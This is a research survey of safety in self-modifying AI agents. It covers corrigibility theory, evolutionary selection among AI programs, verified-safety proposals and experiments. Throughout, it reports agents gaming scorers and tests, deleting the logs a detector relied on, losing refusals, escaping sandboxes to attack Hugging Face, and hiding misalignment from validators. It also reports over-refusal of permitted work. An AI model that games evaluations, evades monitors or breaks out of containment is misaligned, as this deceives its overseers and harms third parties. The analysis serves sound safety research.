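Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that error shrinks when the agents modifying themselves are corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from the people in charge of them. A corrigible agent with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants can still work out that the overseer would like that idea to be more accurate, so it will help build a successor that understands the overseer better. Designers would then only have to get close enough to the target, because later versions would move towards it. Christiano therefore describes a basin of attraction, a region from which a system returns to the same place after a small disturbance.

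Max Harms wants to give an AI the sole goal of empowering the people it works for without manipulating them, and he expects a similar basin. An almost-corrigible AI doesn't protect its current goals, so it should help its makers correct the remaining faults.

Christiano adds the condition that the agent must not jump to a completely different part of the landscape. In the linear model, this means λ depends on m. Suppose λ is 0.9 while m is below 0.5 and 1.1 above 0.5. If each edit adds an ordinary error of 0.01, an agent that starts at 0 never gets past 0.1. But a single edit that adds 0.5 to its misalignment can put it outside the basin, where each version is more misaligned than the last. If each edit carries even a small independent risk of such a jump, a jump eventually becomes likely. Designers therefore still need a risk budget for large errors.

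Another objection is that people and agents can correct only the faults they can detect. The essay *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares the problem to building a new kind of cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake. The builder can find and fix every leak there, but the ship must survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear, and the lake has no storms. The builder therefore has to understand how the ocean differs from the lake and strengthen the parts that the lake never stresses.

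Early tests take place when an AI controls little and has learned little since its training. Its situation is different after it has run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself with its engineers' approval and thought hard about its own aims. An AI that habitually defers to people could pass every early test, then lose the habit once it examines whether it endorses it. Training can make this harder to detect. If engineers add examples that penalise a bad behaviour, the behaviour stops, but they often can't tell whether they have removed its cause or taught the model to pass the test.

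The linear model can express this by splitting misalignment into visible and hidden parts. Suppose each edit adds 0.009 of visible misalignment and 0.001 of hidden misalignment, and that people and the agent together remove a tenth of the visible misalignment per edit but none of the hidden misalignment.

| Edits | Visible misalignment | Hidden misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.090 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.090 | 1.0 |
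| 10,000 | 0.090 | 10 |

An engineer who measured only the visible part would conclude that the agent was safely inside the basin.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that an agent asked to find and report its own hidden faults is in much the same position as its engineers, since it too has to guess how it will think after changes that have not happened yet. The essay makes a similar argument against relying on the agent's written reasoning, because a desire that the agent hasn't yet had occasion to consider won't appear there. Introducing the changes slowly and testing throughout may also fail, because a highly capable agent that discovers it would rather not be corrected may recognise the tests and pass them.

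The essay accepts that better tools and more testing would improve the odds, but concludes that corrigibility will almost certainly not survive the later changes. It bases this estimate on imagining many designs that would pass every test but fail later, and judging how many are plausible. It acknowledges that someone looking for failures this way may overestimate the risk. The argument shows that a record of successful repairs is weak evidence about kinds of faults nobody has yet detected. But the case for near-certain failure depends on how common such faults are, which the argument doesn't show.

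Christiano's argument is strongest for misunderstandings that the overseer would recognise once someone pointed them out. It is much weaker for an agent that understands what the overseer wants but is losing interest in it. An older idea of corrigibility, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies less on repair. The designers would have to ensure from the start that the agent always allows for the possibility that it is flawed. They could then correct its other faults by trial and error.

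### Corrigible agents that create other agents

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to build corrigibility into the utility function. The model is a game in which the agent proposes an action in each round. It can wait for a person to approve the action, go ahead without approval or shut itself down. A person who is asked can approve or switch the agent off. The agent's utility is a weighted sum of five parts, from the most to the least important:

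- waiting for approval
- keeping the off switch working
- telling the truth
- avoiding irreversible side effects
- doing the task

The weights are far enough apart that the agent can't gain by breaking a safety rule to do better at the task. Nayebi proves that, in a single round, every optimal agent of this kind waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. If the agent's utility function and planning are slightly wrong, the probability of a violation is at most a constant times the total error.

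For a game of T rounds, the bound on the probability of any violation is the one-round bound multiplied by

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1).

The powers of 1/γ appear for the same reason as in the work of Tětek and colleagues. The theorem limits the planning error only as measured from the first round, and that measure discounts mistakes made in later rounds.

The bound grows much faster here because of another premise. An agent that breaks a safety rule must lose more than it could gain in all later rounds together, and a patient agent can gain a great deal later. Nayebi's condition can hold only if γ is below 1/11, and γ can come close to that limit only when the four safety weights are nearly in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1 : 1. So the theorem applies only to agents that value the next round at less than 1/11 of the present one, and the bound grows more than elevenfold with each extra round. If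 the one-round bound is one in a million, the bound for six rounds is at least 0.18. For seven rounds it exceeds 1, so the theorem can't rule out failure by then, though it doesn't show that such agents would fail. If the agent met the error limit afresh in every round, the union bound would replace the long sum with T.

Nayebi's other guarantees for many rounds are also weak. The model includes a measure of lost human control, from 0 to 1, and the theorem limits the probability that this measure exceeds a given level. For 100 rounds, that limit is always at least 0.995. The theorem also gives a condition under which people benefit on balance from using the agent, but that condition can hold only if the worst expected result in any round equals the best possible one and the agent makes no errors.

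The agents in this game can create other agents, which makes the theorem relevant to self-modification. Nayebi defines agent creation so that the new agent inherits all five parts of the utility function exactly. Corrigibility therefore passes to descendants by assumption. In the linear model, this amounts to setting λ = 1 and ε = 0 for inherited values. One part of the utility function penalises changes to the agent's own values, but the theorem doesn't cover copies that come out slightly wrong.

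Nayebi separately treats the case where an attacker overwrites the agent's values. As the undecidability results suggest, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever break the rules. Nayebi claims that an efficient randomised check can decide whether the agent is safe for a limited number of steps, where "safe" means that the probability of a violation is exactly zero. Sampling can't establish this, because an agent that guesses a 100-bit password at random and misbehaves only if the guess is right would pass any realistic number of trials.

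### Evolution among self-designing AIs

The models so far follow one line of successors, but a developer can also run many versions and give more computing power to the ones that do well. In Eigen's threshold, random copying errors limit how much information can survive. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces these errors with deliberate design. Each program produces new programs with probabilities that depend only on its code. People don't control these designs, but they do control each program's fitness, which is the amount of computing power they allocate to its descendants.

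Fitness need not rise in this model. If every program produces a single, slightly worse successor, fitness can fall to zero. A program's long-term success depends on its descendants' fitness, not its own. Suppose program A has fitness 3 and all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 2. After ten generations, A's line has grown by a factor of 3 and B's by a factor of 512.

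Harris shows that average fitness can oscillate forever even if every program has at least some fixed chance η of producing a successor no less fit than itself, because a successor that is just as fit may have much worse descendants. A stronger condition, η-locking, ensures convergence. It requires every program to have at least a chance η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces further copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the average fitness of the population converges to the highest value that any line of descent can reach or approach.

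The proof compares growth rates. Suppose an unlocked program always has the highest possible fitness, 2, and η is 0.1. In each generation, a tenth of its offspring become locked copies, so its unlocked line grows by a factor of 1.8 while the locked copies double. After 50 generations, 99.5% of the population is locked. In general, as fitness approaches its maximum, almost the whole population consists of programs that have stopped modifying themselves.

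A developer could approximate η-locking by always reserving some computing power for unchanged copies of earlier versions. This protects good versions from bad successors, as an archive does. But the model gives each program a fixed fitness, whereas an old version may become less useful as its tasks change. The upper limit on fitness is also essential, because without it exceptionally fit new programs can repeatedly outgrow all the locked copies and leave many useless offspring. A large share of the population then has zero fitness even as average fitness keeps reaching new highs.

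### When fitness and safety differ

Convergence to maximum fitness is desirable only if the fittest programs are also safe. Harris lets μ(f) be the average benefit to people from a program of fitness f. If μ is continuous, the expected benefit converges to the value of μ at the maximum fitness, which can be negative. For example, if benefit rises until fitness reaches 1.5 and then falls to −1 at the maximum fitness of 2, the expected benefit converges to −1.

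Proving that the share of bad programs tends to zero also isn't enough if one bad program can cause a catastrophe. A share of one in a million still means one bad program in a population of a million, and the theorem doesn't establish how fast the share falls. Harris notes that if the possible harm is unbounded, the expected outcome can be infinitely bad even while fitness converges to its maximum.

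Deception is the most worrying way for fitness and safety to diverge. Harris finds that if a program's fitness is the sum of what it gains from real ability and from misleading its human evaluators, evolution selects for both. Harris suggests basing fitness on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling people but would not reward safety. Agents have also fooled automatic scoring by deleting logs or weakening tests.

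Even without deception, unsafe programs can take over if safety slightly reduces fitness. Suppose safe programs are 1% less fit than unsafe ones because their checks take time, and all programs copy themselves faithfully. If 99.9% of the population starts out safe, only about 4% is safe after 1,000 generations. People can reverse this because they control the programs' fitness. If inspectors find and remove 2% of the unsafe programs in each generation, the unsafe share shrinks from one in a thousand to about 4 in 100 million over the same period. The critical detection rate is 1% per generation, equal to the safe programs' fitness disadvantage.

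Above this rate, inspections limit the unsafe share but may not eliminate it. If one in a thousand offspring of safe programs is unsafe, the same inspections hold the unsafe share at about 10%. That might be acceptable for faults that people can repair, but not for a program that can do irreversible harm. The calculation assumes that unsafe programs don't get better at avoiding inspection. Any that do will leave more descendants, and unsafe programs will take over once the detection rate falls below 1%.

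## What experiments with self-modifying agents show about the assumptions

The theorems depend on assumptions that real systems may not meet, such as a fixed safety constraint, safeguards that fail independently and an evaluation that the agent can't influence. Since 2025, researchers have tested these assumptions on agents that edit their own memories, rules, tools or code.

Most of the experiments keep the language model fixed and change only what surrounds it. This makes causes easier to trace, because a change in behaviour must come from the edited material or from chance. But these experiments can't show what would happen if each edit also made the model more capable.

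### Safety loss without an attacker

The risk from each edit depends on how often the proposer suggests an unsafe one. Such suggestions may not be rare, even when nobody is attacking the system. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found large safety losses in agents that had only practised ordinary tasks.

In one experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on real software problems for three rounds and recorded strategies drawn from its attempts. It refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code when its memory was empty, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its context, and the share of requests that led to a successful attack rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The strategies made the agent less safe, but this comparison doesn't show whether it had learned something dangerous or whether any large amount of coding advice would have had the same effect.

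Another experiment used a program that rearranges an agent's workflow to raise its score on short programming tasks. After 20 rounds, the refusal rate had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow looked harmless, since it only generated three answers independently and selected the best. For a malicious request, however, the selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer. When one answer contained code for contacting an attacker's server and another only printed a message, the selection step chose the one that contacted the server. Von Neumann's majority gates use redundant copies to remove errors, but here the extra copies gave the selection step more chances to find a harmful answer.

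Safety can also collapse suddenly. A simulated customer-service agent stayed about equally safe for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to associate refunds with high ratings, and by round 60 its results on the safety test had collapsed. The test had only ten queries, but the case suggests that a long stable record may be weak evidence that the next few changes will be safe.

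None of these systems tested safety before keeping a change. The results therefore show which unsafe edits can get through when changes are judged by a performance score, but they don't show how many a proper safety test would miss. When Shao and colleagues gave the coding agent a simple warning to treat its memories as reference material, its refusal rate rose, but only to 66.9%.

The study also does not clearly show how stronger models would behave. In 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, the researchers gave seven models memories of which actions had earned good feedback. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases, though they never did so without the memories. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, although both were leading models at the time.

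### Edits that pass one at a time

An edit that fixes one failure can cause another. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use a validator to check for such side effects. When their agent fails, it writes itself a new rule. The validator then replays up to three recorded failures and up to two sessions that contain behaviour worth protecting. It approves the rule if the target score rises by at least 0.05 in one of the failures and no score falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

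The researchers ran this system 16 times, with four models and three families of benchmarks, and paired each run with one in which the same agent wrote no rules. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the validator rejected 1,062. Replay decided 383 of these rejections, including 211 in which the rule fixed the failure it was written for but made something else worse. Replay also led to 420 approvals, so of the 631 rules that fixed their target in replay, a third damaged other behaviour. A validator that checked only the original failure would have accepted those 211 rules too.

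The true proportion could be higher or lower. Two protected sessions are a very small sample of everything the agent used to do well, so the validator must have missed some damage. Random variation may also explain some of the 211 cases. Replaying five sessions on four scores gives 20 comparisons. If chance alone produced a drop of 0.05 in 2% of comparisons, independently, the validator would reject a third of all harmless rules. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay gives the same verdict. Some of the drops, such as one of 0.60 in task completion, are hard to attribute to chance.

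The type of evidence mattered a great deal. Replay was not possible on Terminal-Bench, so the validator only checked whether the failure became rarer over the next three sessions, and it rejected no rules in any of the four runs.

In one configuration, performance declined as approved rules accumulated. On AppWorld, a set of tasks that use everyday apps, GPT-5.6 Luna at first scored 0.017 higher with its rules than without them, but in the last quarter of the tasks it scored 0.016 lower. By then, the average number of active rules had grown from 13 to 70, and the model was reading 2.5 times as much text per turn as the agent without rules. The rules may have contradicted one another, or their number may have distracted the model.

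The decline is weak evidence of a general trend. Tayebati and colleagues could trace performance over time in five configurations, and it improved in three. The decline has a p-value of 0.022, but if no configuration had a real trend, at least one of five tests would give a value that low about one time in ten.

The decline doesn't contradict the inductive argument for safe self-modification, because this validator only samples the successor's behaviour. It tests each new rule together with all the active rules, and a separate check replays every recorded failure with the full set of rules. But that check only detects drops of at least 0.05 in individual cases, and the total decline was 0.033, spread over many tasks.

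The study measured reliability, not safety, and assumed that the agent was not trying to deceive the validator. The experiment can't show whether a stronger model would handle 70 rules without trouble or write more ambitious rules with wider side effects. It does show that several current models often write fixes with side effects, even under the sparse tests used here.

### Requirements that change after the test

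A validator can work perfectly and still approve an edit that later becomes unsafe. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that decide whether a request has permission. The original program checks permission before every action. A typical edit saves money by storing the answer and checking again only when the user's access token gets a new version number. The edited program passes every test, but the service later introduces delegated permission, which depends on a grant that someone else holds. Revoking that grant doesn't change the token's version number, so the edited program keeps acting without permission.

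Three models each produced 24 histories of such edits, with full testing at every step. When the new rule arrived after four generations, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. The original program remained correct in every history. Its repeated checks had looked wasteful only because no test covered a situation that needed them.

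The failures were easy to repair, but the repaired programs were not always used. In a further 48 histories, the researchers used archive and selection code from published self-improving systems, which ranked programs by their recorded scores. When those scores were not updated, the same 22 unsafe programs remained top-ranked through 100 rounds of editing, although every affected archive contained a correct alternative. Updating the scores removed all the failures on the original test suite, but after 60 rounds, 3 of the 48 programs were still unsafe on new combinations of events.

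A developer also has to decide which programs to recheck. The table gives the number of unsafe programs in use at the end of the first 72 histories.

| What the system rechecks after the change | Unsafe on the original suite | Unsafe on new combinations of events |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 23 |
| Only the program it will edit next | 22 | 23 |
| Only the program it will run | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

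The induction behind safe self-modification also assumes that the version that stays in place after an edit is rejected is safe. If that version has already failed, rejecting every replacement leaves the failed version running. Zhang and colleagues started from 42 failed programs and had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose two repairs per program. The validator rejected both proposals in 6 cases for GPT and 8 for Sonnet. In all 14 cases, keeping the current program left the system unsafe, while returning to the original made it safe. The original is a good fallback only if it passes the current tests. In a separate trial where a change invalidated every earlier program, the system had to stop until a new one passed.

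The choice of which program to edit next affects how much error a successor inherits, which is λ in the simple model of misalignment above. Three other editors tried to repair the same 42 programs over six generations. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the editors worked from the failed version, compared with one when they worked from the original. Most of the difference came from one editor, Qwen3 Coder, while another, Devstral 2, repaired its programs either way.

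Editing could be safe and still keep its benefits. In a larger comparison, editing with full testing from the start produced fully correct programs that used over 43% fewer resources to run than the originals, not counting the resources used for testing.

These experiments gave the developer unusual advantages. The original program was correct, the validator made no mistakes within the tested conditions, and new tests arrived at the same time as the new rule. In practice, a developer may learn of a changed dependency only after harm has occurred. A better optimiser might remove more of the checks that seem unnecessary and cause more failures of this kind, but three editors are too few to establish a trend.

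### Safeguards that disappear behind one another

When safeguards overlap, the loss of any one can go unnoticed. Suppose four safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions, independently. One dangerous action in 10,000 gets past all four. Deleting one safeguard raises this to one in 1,000, but a test with 200 dangerous actions would still have an 82% chance of showing no harm.

In *Masked Erosion* (2026), So, Liu and Long studied this problem in an assistant whose notes contain login details for several people. The four written safeguards were a statement of who owns each note and instructions to compare stored login details with the requester's own, to check the account after logging in, and never to act for someone else. They measured harm for all 16 combinations. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either the ownership statement or the instruction to compare login details was enough to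 keep misuse at or below 5% of runs, the limit for calling a harness "protected".

The researchers then ran 411 editing loops in the login environment and a simulated cleanup service, using ten acceptance rules. In most loops, they proposed deleting a random safeguard in each of eight rounds. The simplest rule accepts an edit if the edited version solves more of the 40 test tasks than the old one. In the login environment, this rule accepted 48% of the deletions, mostly because of random variation, and five of six loops ended unprotected. A variant of the rule used in *Self-Harness* accepted 44%, and two of six loops ended unprotected. A rule that requires a statistically significant improvement accepted only 4%, and all six loops stayed protected.

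Auditing for harm prevented immediate danger but did not preserve the backup safeguards. In the table, "reserve" means the smallest number of further deletions that would leave the harness unprotected. The reserve started at 2.

| Acceptance rule | Loops that ended unprotected | Average reserve at the end | Misuse when a weaker model uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tasks solved | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
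| More tasks solved, and a 120-run harm audit | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| More tasks solved, and safe without any one safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Significantly more tasks solved | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The last column shows a common cause of failure. DeepSeek could rely on either of two safeguards, but the weaker Qwen3-30B relied mainly on the label that says who owns each note. If an editing loop had deleted that label, replacing DeepSeek with Qwen disabled the remaining protection all at once. Qwen misused login details in 89 of 200 runs without the label, compared with 2 of 200 with the label and at least one other safeguard.

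Significance tests protect safeguards only when deleting them brings no real benefit. In one version of the cleanup service, the agent could take only three steps, and the safeguards used up most of them. The agent completed 30% of its harmless tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Deleting a safeguard really did improve the measured score, so the significance test often accepted the deletion.

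More data made this worse. The researchers set up one safeguard, a rule to ask the owner before deleting anything, so that it reduced success by 15 percentage points. All six loops kept the safeguard with 20 tasks per test but lost it with 40, because the larger sample was enough to detect the benefit of removing it.

Removing each safeguard in turn and testing what remains can preserve redundancy. In the three-step version, this kept all six loops protected but reduced success on harmless tasks by 35 percentage points. Forbidding edits to the rule about asking the owner also kept all six protected and reduced success by only 5 points, but the developer has to know in advance which rule matters.

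Protecting the text of a rule may not protect the behaviour. GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, kept every rule about login details word for word in three optimisation runs, but in two of them it added an instruction to log in with the stored details whenever necessary. With the two resulting harnesses, DeepSeek still caused no harm, but Qwen misused login details in 2 of 40 runs with one and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none in 80 with the original harness.

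Because the researchers planted most of the deletions, the study doesn't estimate how often real systems lose safeguards. Of the 177 predictions they registered in advance, 113 held and 49 failed. The harm after a change of model appeared mainly with weak models that completed only about 5% of the harmless tasks. With two stronger models, the difference between acceptance rules was 2.5 percentage points and could have been zero. A stronger model might need fewer written safeguards, but this experiment can't show whether it would respect them if it had a reason to get around them.

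### Evaluators that agents exploit

A trusted base stops an agent from changing its evaluator, but the agent can still exploit the evaluator's existing flaws. In the Infinity Machine, Ganesan noticed no attempt to break through the barrier around the scoring programs, but the agents exploited lenient scoring four times, usually within one round of proposals.

One task was to build the smallest neural network that can add 10-digit numbers, and the score depended on the number of parameters. An agent reached "one parameter" in two and a half minutes by writing four of its five parameters into the program as constants. In a search for planets in telescope data, another agent noticed that the scorer did not limit credit for signals that appeared only once or twice, and submitted 240 single events and 39 double ones.

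Across 14 research problems, 39 of 104 recorded runs beat their starting score. Eight of these improved at least partly because of a scorer that Ganesan later corrected. Two scorers remained exploitable for a full round before he fixed them. Although these agents were solving research problems rather than editing themselves, a validator for self-edits that relied on similar scores would have the same weakness.

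Better instructions did not stop the gaming. Ganesan found that hidden test data and deliberate attempts to fool the scorer before using it did work, but these measures missed one error. In a run without human involvement, an agent wrote a scorer that gave worse solutions higher scores. The scorer passed a set of known cases, an audit by a second agent and a final check by a third. More checks of the same kind would not have helped, because all three tested whether the scorer recognised valid solutions and none tested whether it ranked them correctly.

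An agent can also remove the evidence that an evaluator needs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own Python code over 80 rounds, and its success rate on real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. The agent could not edit the archive of earlier versions or the rule that chose which version to develop next. The final version also scored 28.9% on a different benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the original, so the gains were not limited to one test. Zhang and colleagues report no harmful or malicious behaviour in the resulting agents.

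They also tried to use the system to reduce hallucination, language models' tendency to make things up. According to So and colleagues, the system removed the logging that its hallucination detector relied on. Ganesan cites the project as a documented case of a system gaming its own tests. An agent can make a detector useless without editing it if the agent controls the records the detector reads, so those records must also belong to the trusted base.

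The trusted base also includes the barrier around the agent. In 2026, agents under test acted outside their intended environments. Chen and colleagues consider this kind of failure relevant to self-modifying agents even when self-modification did not cause it.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, while Ganesan's agents used the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. If an agent using either model games an evaluator, the evaluator has a flaw. If agents using one model fail to game it, agents using a stronger model may still succeed. In two of Ganesan's four cases, the agents described the exploit in their own notes or reports before he found it in the scores. An agent that had learned to hide its exploits would give no such warning. Ganesan did not systematically search the records for hidden attempts.

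## From theorem to control: specifications, world models and safety cases

A theorem about edits guarantees only that every accepted edit meets some stated condition. Suppose the condition is that no successor sends a file to an address outside a fixed list. Before a developer can conclude that customers are safe, someone has to check that the list matches the real network. Even if it does, data could still leave by another route, such as an employee pasting the agent's report into an email, and the agent could harm customers without any leak by deleting their records.

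### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose writing such missing premises down as mathematics. Their guaranteed safe system has three components:

- A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

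The world model has to cover every future effect that matters for the specification. For a self-modifying agent, that includes the effects of all its successors, which is also why the Gödel machine needed axioms about its environment. But if the verifier checks each output before it takes effect, nobody has to predict the agent's edits. The guarantee holds even if people can't interpret the agent, provided the agent can't change the world model, the specification or the verifier.

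Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence, and they compare AI testing to early bridge building. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers had a better theory, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade. In AI, testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

The proposal grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows some of the levels.

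| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be faithful simplifications of physical laws |
| Specification (levels 0–7) | 2: plain language that an AI interprets | 3: handwritten formal rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
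| Verifier (levels 0–10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 6: testing that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

For a strong guarantee, they want a verifier at level 8 or above. The benchmark checks in most current self-modifying systems are at about level 2. A high level on one scale can't make up for a low level on another. For example, a flawless proof about a simulator that nobody has inspected guarantees only that the agent is safe in the simulator.

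Any chance that the world model is wrong at each step accumulates, just as a validator's errors accumulate over edits, so the risk budget has to cover both. A developer can make the validator stricter with each edit, but this does not make the world model more accurate. Edits may even make the model less accurate, because a successor with new tools can bring about situations that its designers never considered.

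### The case for proof all the way down

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also contributed to the proposal above, made the stronger claim in 2023 that building AI systems to provably meet human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. No agent, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically or physically impossible. A proof would therefore hold against an agent far more capable than its designers, whereas a filter without a proof may have a gap that such an agent can find.

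In the design Dalrymple and colleagues describe, the proofs start with the hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips. Each sensor, memory device and processor comes with a proof that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. For example, a sensor might erase its cryptographic keys when someone opens it. Engineers then combine these parts into larger systems, whose proofs rely on the proofs of the parts.

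An AI could search for a program together with a proof that it meets its specification, and a checker of a few hundred lines could confirm the proof, so people would not need to understand the program or the proof. For a neural network, automated tools might extract the algorithm it has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

All this depends on proofs becoming much easier to produce, since specialists still need a long time to prove even simple properties of software. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to automate the work with an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover. It would learn mathematics and computer science but little about the rest of the world, and it could only add proved statements to a library.

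But making proofs easier to produce would not fix a wrong premise. An agent can still cause harm in a way that the specification doesn't mention or the world model doesn't include, even though Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no agent can break a valid proof.

### Can a world model be good enough?

In a 2024 discussion of how to argue that an AI is safe, Anthropic says a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge much of the difficulty. Even a perfect model of physics isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from physical laws. They also doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to inspect, and note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

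Their main reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. The model can list everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe in every case. This makes the guarantee more trustworthy but harder to obtain. If the list includes doing the opposite of what the agent advises, the verifier will reject almost all medical advice.

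They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is less convincing, because an agent needs to find only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the agent might try. The agent's knowledge may also be in a form that no auditor can read.

A third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Writing the assumptions down is useful, but it doesn't make them true, and some safeguards need far fewer of them than others. For example, disconnecting a computer from the internet requires a model of its cables and radios, but not of everything its software might do online.

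Designers can also check the assumptions while the system is running. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, if monitors detect conditions outside the scenarios that the proof covers, a backup system takes over with a smaller set of core safety rules and weaker assumptions about the road. This works for a car because it can usually slow down and stop, but it is much harder to find a safe fallback for an agent that has already published something.

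*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still treats verifiable world models as a goal. It proposes an agent that learns a predictive model and builds a simplified symbolic version for a verifier to analyse. As evidence that this is feasible, it cites separate successes, including methods that measure how much accuracy the simplification loses and others that use learned local models to guarantee safe policy improvements. If a self-modifying agent combined these methods and kept refining the model that the verifier relies on, the model would no longer be part of the trusted base, and each refinement would need validation too.

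*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy is not enough to show that a world model is safe. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or feedback, and can persist when the model is updated. Planning makes rare errors more dangerous because a planner searches for the plan that looks best. Suppose a model misjudges one plan in 10,000 and a planner uses it to compare 100,000 plans. The model will misjudge about ten of them, and a plan that it greatly overrates is likely to rank first.

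### Limits on the action space

A safety specification is easiest to write for a system that can do only a few things. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. Suppose an AI agent designs DNA sequences and sends them to such a machine. A control chip checks every 50-letter stretch of each order against a list of dangerous sequences and refuses the order if it finds a match. The specification is that the machine never produces a sequence on the list, and the world model only has to describe the chip and the machine.

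Like the fixed wrapper described earlier, this guarantee survives any edit to the agent, as long as the chip, the list and the wiring belong to the trusted base. But it is much narrower than a guarantee that nobody will use the agent to make a pathogen. That would also require separate safeguards for dangerous sequences missing from the list and for harmless-looking fragments of 40 letters that someone orders and joins elsewhere.

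It is harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether a dose of a drug is harmful depends on the user's age, kidney function and other medicines, so the specification would need a detailed model of the user. A rule against advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful avoids the need for that model, but requires a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. Even with perfect information, people would disagree about borderline cases.

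A simpler measure, such as the number of users who report being hurt, may match people's judgements in ordinary cases but fail once an agent optimises for it. The agent could reduce the number by discouraging complaints. Designers can instead use a cautious rule that is sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as forbidding all advice about doses. A sound validator can check that an agent follows this rule, but the rule also blocks much useful advice.

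Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal account of what the AI should do, and that AI systems could help find flaws in proposed specifications. They also point out that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, nobody can formally define what it means for a self-driving car to recognise every pedestrian correctly, but a rule that the car must not hit anyone is much easier to state.

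AI developers already limit the action space. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI isolates these models in restricted virtual machines, cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet, and has its strongest models try to break out. These measures followed an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone.

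A barrier's protection is limited by how well the developer knows the routes through it. In another incident, an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot during a training task, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The protection also weakens on release, because customers want agents that can use the internet. OpenAI says that alignment and other controls become more important as models gain wider access.

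### Theorems about growth

Some threshold results concern how fast an AI can improve, regardless of what it does. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, ask when capability could become infinite in a finite time. If capability I always grows at a rate of at least

a · I^p, with p > 1,

then it becomes infinite no later than

I(0)^(1−p) / (a(p−1)).

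Suppose capability starts at 1, a is 0.1 per year and growth follows the formula exactly. With p = 2, capability reaches 10 after nine years and 100 after 9.9 years, and the formula gives no finite value at ten years. With p = 1, growth is exponential, and capability is about 2.5 after nine years and remains finite at all later times.

To rule out a runaway, Jafari and colleagues separate the effect of resources from the effect of capability. They assume that capability I grows at a rate of at most Φ(I) · φ(t), where φ depends on power, cooling and data bandwidth, and Φ describes how much faster a more capable system improves with the same resources. If φ has an upper limit and Φ grows no faster than in proportion to I, capability can't become infinite in a finite time. They derive a limit on φ from a facility's electricity supply and the physical minimum energy needed to erase one bit of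 information.

A power cap is therefore not enough by itself. If Φ(I) = I² and φ stays at 0.1, capability becomes infinite after ten years even though the power supply never grows. An operator can measure power with a meter but has to estimate Φ from past progress. A self-modifying agent may discover a kind of improvement that hasn't occurred before.

The theorem also permits extremely fast growth. A system that doubles its capability every month never runs away in this sense, but after two years it is nearly 17 million times as capable.

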